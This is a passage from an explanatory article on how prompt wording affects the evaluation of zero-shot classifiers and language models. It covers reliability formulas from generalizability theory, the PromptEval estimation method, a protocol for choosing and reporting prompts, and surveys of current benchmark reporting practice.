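Which prompts are acceptable also depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. An evaluator looking for a classifier's best score can add helpful information, such as "a type of pet", as long as it doesn't reveal the answer for a particular image. The same addition would invalidate a test of whether paraphrases change the score, because it gives the model new information. An estimate of the performance users get should include the prompts they actually write, even if some are vague, misspelt or not quite equivalent to one another, because removing those would make the estimate less accurate.

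## How should evaluators choose prompts and report the variation?

Evaluators should choose several independently written prompts before they see any test scores, run every model on all of them, and publish the result for each prompt. How many prompts they need depends on how differently the prompts affect the models, which a small pilot study can estimate. Testing a language model with 100 templates can take about as much compute as testing it twice with one, and for contrastive models such as CLIP, extra templates add almost no compute.

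### Splitting the variance into parts

Educational researchers developed generalizability theory to measure how much of an exam mark depends on the student and how much on the examiner and the choice of questions. To apply it to classifiers, an evaluator runs several models with several prompts on the same test items (images or texts) and splits the variance in the results by source.

| Part of the variance | Meaning | Can it change the ranking? |
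|---|---|---|
| Models | some models are better on average | this is what the test should measure |
| Prompts | some prompts are harder for every model | no |
| Items | some items are harder for every model | no |
| Prompt by item | some prompts make certain items harder for every model | no |
| Model by prompt | some prompts suit one model better than another | yes |
| Model by item | some items suit one model better than another | yes |
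| Remainder | random variation and more complex interactions | yes |

The reliability of a ranking is the share of the variance between the models' scores that comes from real differences between the models:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_p\, n_i}}$$

The four variances are for the models (*m*), the model-by-prompt interaction (*mp*), the model-by-item interaction (*mi*) and the residual (*e*). The test uses *n<sub>p</sub>* prompts and *n<sub>i</sub>* items.

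Suppose the models' true averages have a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of three points) and the model-by-prompt interaction has a variance of 16 (four points). If we ignore other errors, the reliability with one prompt is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36. Averaging over eight prompts divides the interaction variance by eight, which raises the reliability to 9/(9 + 2) = 0.82.

Adding test items would not help here, because the formula divides the model-by-prompt variance only by the number of prompts. With one prompt, reliability stays at or below 0.36 even with a million items. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a similar ceiling for judge models, using the same formula with judges in place of prompts. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, reliability with one judge could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the judge scored. The one-judge ceiling was 0.80 when Anand limited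 the analysis to six current judges.

Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for error from the choice of prompt or judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, computed 95% intervals from comparisons of chatbots scored with one prompt and one judge. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all 15 combinations of prompt and judge, because more data narrowed each interval around the result for a single combination.

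### What repeated runs miss

The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, November 2026) shows how to plan a test with these formulas. It simulates three language models that mark 120 short texts by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination. The scores are meant to rank the texts, so disagreement between the models counts as error.

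| Prompts | Models | Runs | Calls per text | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

In simulated data, repeated runs of one prompt on one model had a typical agreement of 0.93, but the reliability of a single run was only 0.74. Four calls spread over two prompts and two models gave a more reliable result than five calls with the same prompt and model. These figures illustrate the method and don't show how much the choice of prompt matters in practice.

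Kishore also built a preference for longer texts into all three simulated models. Because the models shared this preference, it raised their reliability, and only a comparison with human marks revealed it.

### Why a small prompt share can mislead

Some studies with real data find that prompts account for very little of the variance. In Hardy and Kim (2026), *Knowledge without Wisdom*, 16 language models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned, and split the squared error into parts. The prompt accounted for 2% of the variation in error, and the interaction between model and prompt accounted for another 2%. They conclude that changing the prompt is unlikely to make such ratings reliably better.

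This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The study compared only a few prompting techniques, so the 95% interval for the prompt's share is wide, from 0 to 58%. The interaction between model, prompt and transcript also accounted for 14%, so the choice of prompt affected which lessons a given model misjudged, even though it had little effect on the average error.

The share of variance due to prompts also depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. When Messing tested three models on the multiple-choice test MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and the prompt-related parts made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing reasonably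 excluded this prompt because it did not ask for the same form of answer, but one such decision can determine whether a benchmark looks stable or highly sensitive to prompt wording.

### How many prompts are enough?

In the invented comparison from the previous section, model A leads model B by 2, 4, −6, 1 and 4 points under the five prompts. The average lead is 1.0 point. The standard deviation of the five differences is 4.1, so the standard error of the average is

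$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{4.1}{\sqrt{5}} = 1.8 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −4 to +6 points, so the five prompts do not show which model is better on average. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 68 prompts, if the lead varied as much across them as it did across these five.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison more precise. If B's five scores had come from five other prompts, the standard error would have been 2.1 instead of 1.8. The improvement is small here because B's score hardly changes from prompt to prompt. It would be much larger for two models that scored poorly on the same prompts.

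The calculation treats the prompts as independent draws from all the prompts that the evaluator cares about. Paraphrases of one original sentence are not independent, because they share much of its wording. If their scores have a standard deviation *σ* and a correlation *r* with one another, the standard error of their average is

$$\text{standard error} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}}$$

If the prompts' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and are uncorrelated, the mean over 80 prompts has a standard error of 0.4 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the standard error is 2.8 points, about the same as with two independent prompts. Adding thousands more paraphrases would barely reduce it, because they all share the peculiarities of the original prompt.

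Starting from several original prompts is much better. If eight people each write a prompt and a language model paraphrases each one ten times, the error under the same assumptions is about 1.0 point. If twenty people each write one prompt, the error is slightly lower, at 0.9 points, with a quarter as many prompts.

### Estimating 100 templates at the cost of two

Running a language model with every template on every question quickly takes a lot of compute. FormatSpread searches only for the best and worst formats, whereas PromptEval (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*) estimates the whole distribution of scores over a given set of templates.

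If a subject has 250 questions and an evaluator wants to know a model's accuracy with each of 100 templates, the full test takes 25,000 calls. Two ordinary evaluations, each using one template, take 500 calls. Spread across all 100 templates, those 500 calls would cover only five questions per template. Averaging five answers would be far too crude, since the result could only be a multiple of 20%.

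PromptEval first chooses which template-question pairs to run. It repeatedly takes a template with the fewest tests so far and, from the questions not yet run with that template, picks one with the fewest tests. This spreads the calls evenly over templates and questions.

It then fits a statistical model to the answers. Template *i* has a quality *θ<sub>i</sub>*, question *j* has a difficulty *β<sub>j</sub>*, and the probability of a correct answer is

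$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\theta_i - \beta_j)\big)}$$

A template with a quality of 1.5 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0.5, and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 2.5. Exam designers use the same formula, with students in place of templates. The formula corrects for luck in which questions a template gets. If a template gets two of its five questions right, but other templates also did poorly on those five, its estimated quality falls less than it otherwise would.

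With so few answers, the separate estimates are still rough. More advanced versions of PromptEval therefore predict a template's quality from features of its text, such as its embedding or punctuation, so results for one template also help estimate the quality of similar ones.

Finally, PromptEval fills in the missing results. For each template, it adds the correct answers it has observed to the predicted probabilities for the untested questions, and divides by the total number of questions, *J*:

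$$\hat S_i = \frac{1}{J}\left(\sum_{j\ \text{tested}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{j\ \text{untested}} \hat P_{ij}\right)$$

Here *Y<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The median of the 100 estimates is the estimate for a typical prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues link the 5th percentile to inexperienced users and the 95th to expert prompt writers.

They checked the method against complete results for 15 open models, 100 templates and all 57 subjects of MMLU. It gave accurate estimates with only as many model calls as two ordinary evaluations. Estimating the median took the fewest calls and estimating the extremes took the most, so an evaluator interested in the worst prompts should plan for more calls.

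In the complete results, each model's average accuracy over all subjects varied relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, the spread between templates averaged around ten points for most models. A single template may therefore be enough to identify the best of these models on MMLU as a whole, but not to compare them on law or chemistry. As in earlier studies, templates that worked well for one model did not consistently work well for others.

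PromptEval's formula gives each template a single quality score, so it can't represent a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others. PromptEval also relies on whatever set of templates the evaluator supplies. If all 100 are near-copies, its estimates will be accurate for those templates but won't show how the model performs on more varied ones.

### A protocol for testing and reporting

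The following steps suit most comparisons of zero-shot classifiers.

1. **Fix the target quantity.** Decide whether the score should describe the best, average or worst prompt, or one particular prompt, and which rewordings count as the same task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, also starts with the purpose of the test. It recommends scoring all models' answers by the same criteria, but lets the purpose decide how far their prompts should match.

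2. **Choose the prompts before seeing test scores.** Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases, with two experts to confirm that they are equivalent. A pilot on separate items can catch faulty prompts, such as one that forgets to ask for a letter. If the target is the best prompt, select it on separate labelled examples too. Even then the choice is uncertain, because in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* the most frequent winner usually came first in no more than 60% of test conditions, even with 200 examples.

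3. **Run all models on the same prompts.** When the target is each model's best prompt, give every model the same candidates and the same amount of tuning.

4. **Repeat some identical calls.** Without repeats, an evaluator may mistake random variation for an effect of wording. A fixed number of repeats is unnecessary. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to testing language models in software engineering, recommends continuing until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out. CLIP needs no repeats, since it gives the same answer every time.

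5. **Publish the whole set-up.** Readers need the exact templates, class names, label set and scoring rule, along with any settings that control randomness. If a judge model scored the answers, they also need its name and prompt.

6. **Report the range and the differences.** Give each model's average, its best and worst scores, and the number of prompts, which affects the range. For comparisons, add the average difference and its standard error.

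For the invented example, the report could read: "Over five prompts, A averaged 70% (range 62–74) and B averaged 69% (range 68–70). A led with four of the five prompts, by 1.0 point on average (standard error 1.8)." This is only slightly longer than two bare percentages, and it warns readers about prompt 3.

Fixing the prompts in advance also makes it harder to pick a flattering result. Messing cites a developer that privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published only the best score. In Messing's simulation, luck alone raised the best of 27 scores by 56 rating points when one judge scored with one prompt. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced this advantage to 32 points but did not remove it, so evaluators should also disclose how many variants they tried.

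### What it costs, and when one prompt will do

For CLIP and similar models, there is little reason to economise, because each further template adds only one sentence per class to encode.

With a language model, running five prompts on every item takes five times as many calls as running one. If only the average matters, the evaluator can avoid the extra calls by assigning each item to one of the prompts at random, using the same assignment for every model. Gan and colleagues made their bias scores much more accurate by spreading a fixed number of responses over many templates in this way. With 1,000 items and five prompts, each model still needs only 1,000 calls, but each prompt gets only 200 items, so a single prompt's accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about three points.

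Adding prompts is not always the best use of money. In Messing's MMLU test, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first. Once all the questions were used, adding prompts cut the remaining error roughly in half. In a test of the safety of chatbots' replies, three prompts and three judges reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

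Testing one prompt is enough when the classifier will run only with that prompt. A company that has built a fixed template into its product does not need to know how the model performs with other templates. One successful prompt can also be enough to show that a model has a capability.

Evaluators can compare two models using one prompt if the lead is much larger than the amount it usually varies between prompts. For models A and B, the lead has a standard deviation of 4.1 points across five prompts, so a lead of less than about eight points under one prompt could easily come from the choice of prompt. With only five prompts, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 12 points. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by using more prompts in the pilot or drawing on earlier studies of similar models and tasks.

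For judge models, Subasic and colleagues recommend one prompt for two-way verdicts, which they found stable, and several for other scales. They also trained a small classifier to recognise cases where rewording the prompt would not change the verdict. This reduced the average number of calls from five to 1.99, so evaluators can avoid most of the extra calls by rewording the prompt only for doubtful cases.

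### Present practice

Common evaluation software has no standard prompt, even for simple tests. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, compared how four popular libraries present the science test GPQA Diamond. Sampling temperature, shown in the last column, controls how random a model's output is.

| Library | Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Required form of answer | Default temperature |
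|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | yes | none stated | 0 |
| simple-evals | yes | last line "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss | no | one of the four letters | 1.0 |
| openbench | no | last line "Answer:" and a letter | 0.5 |

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of one set-up varied about as much. Epoch AI concludes that the prompt usually has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this. That fits Ku's results on the law school test. But Epoch AI's test had only 198 questions, so it could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

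Other settings can matter more than the prompt. Epoch AI found that the company hosting an open model was the largest source of variation, because some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. An evaluator who uses different hosts for different prompts could mistake these faults for prompt sensitivity.

Many published scores lack the details needed to trace such differences. For example, Epoch AI says on its benchmarking site that a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, while the developer reported 65%. Epoch AI suspects that different settings explain the gap, but says benchmark administrators often don't publish their prompt and temperature. Such large gaps seem unusual. In a separate comparison of models released from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI found that most developers' scores on this benchmark were close to its own.

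Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. These settings include the prompt template and the temperature, so the share missing the prompt template may be lower. Some details may have been in the original reports but not in the databases the study used. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

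Papers often don't report uncertainty either. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than a quarter stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) propose that evaluators publish at least the exact template, the generation settings, the rule for ordering items, the number of prompt variants, and how their scores were combined. They also recommend calling a ranking protocol-sensitive if reasonable changes to the test reverse it, instead of publishing one official order.

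For zero-shot classifiers, the list should also include the label set and the scoring rule. Without the label set, for example, a reader of OpenAI's audit of CLIP could not tell whether "child" was one of the labels, and including it reversed the audit's result for young children.
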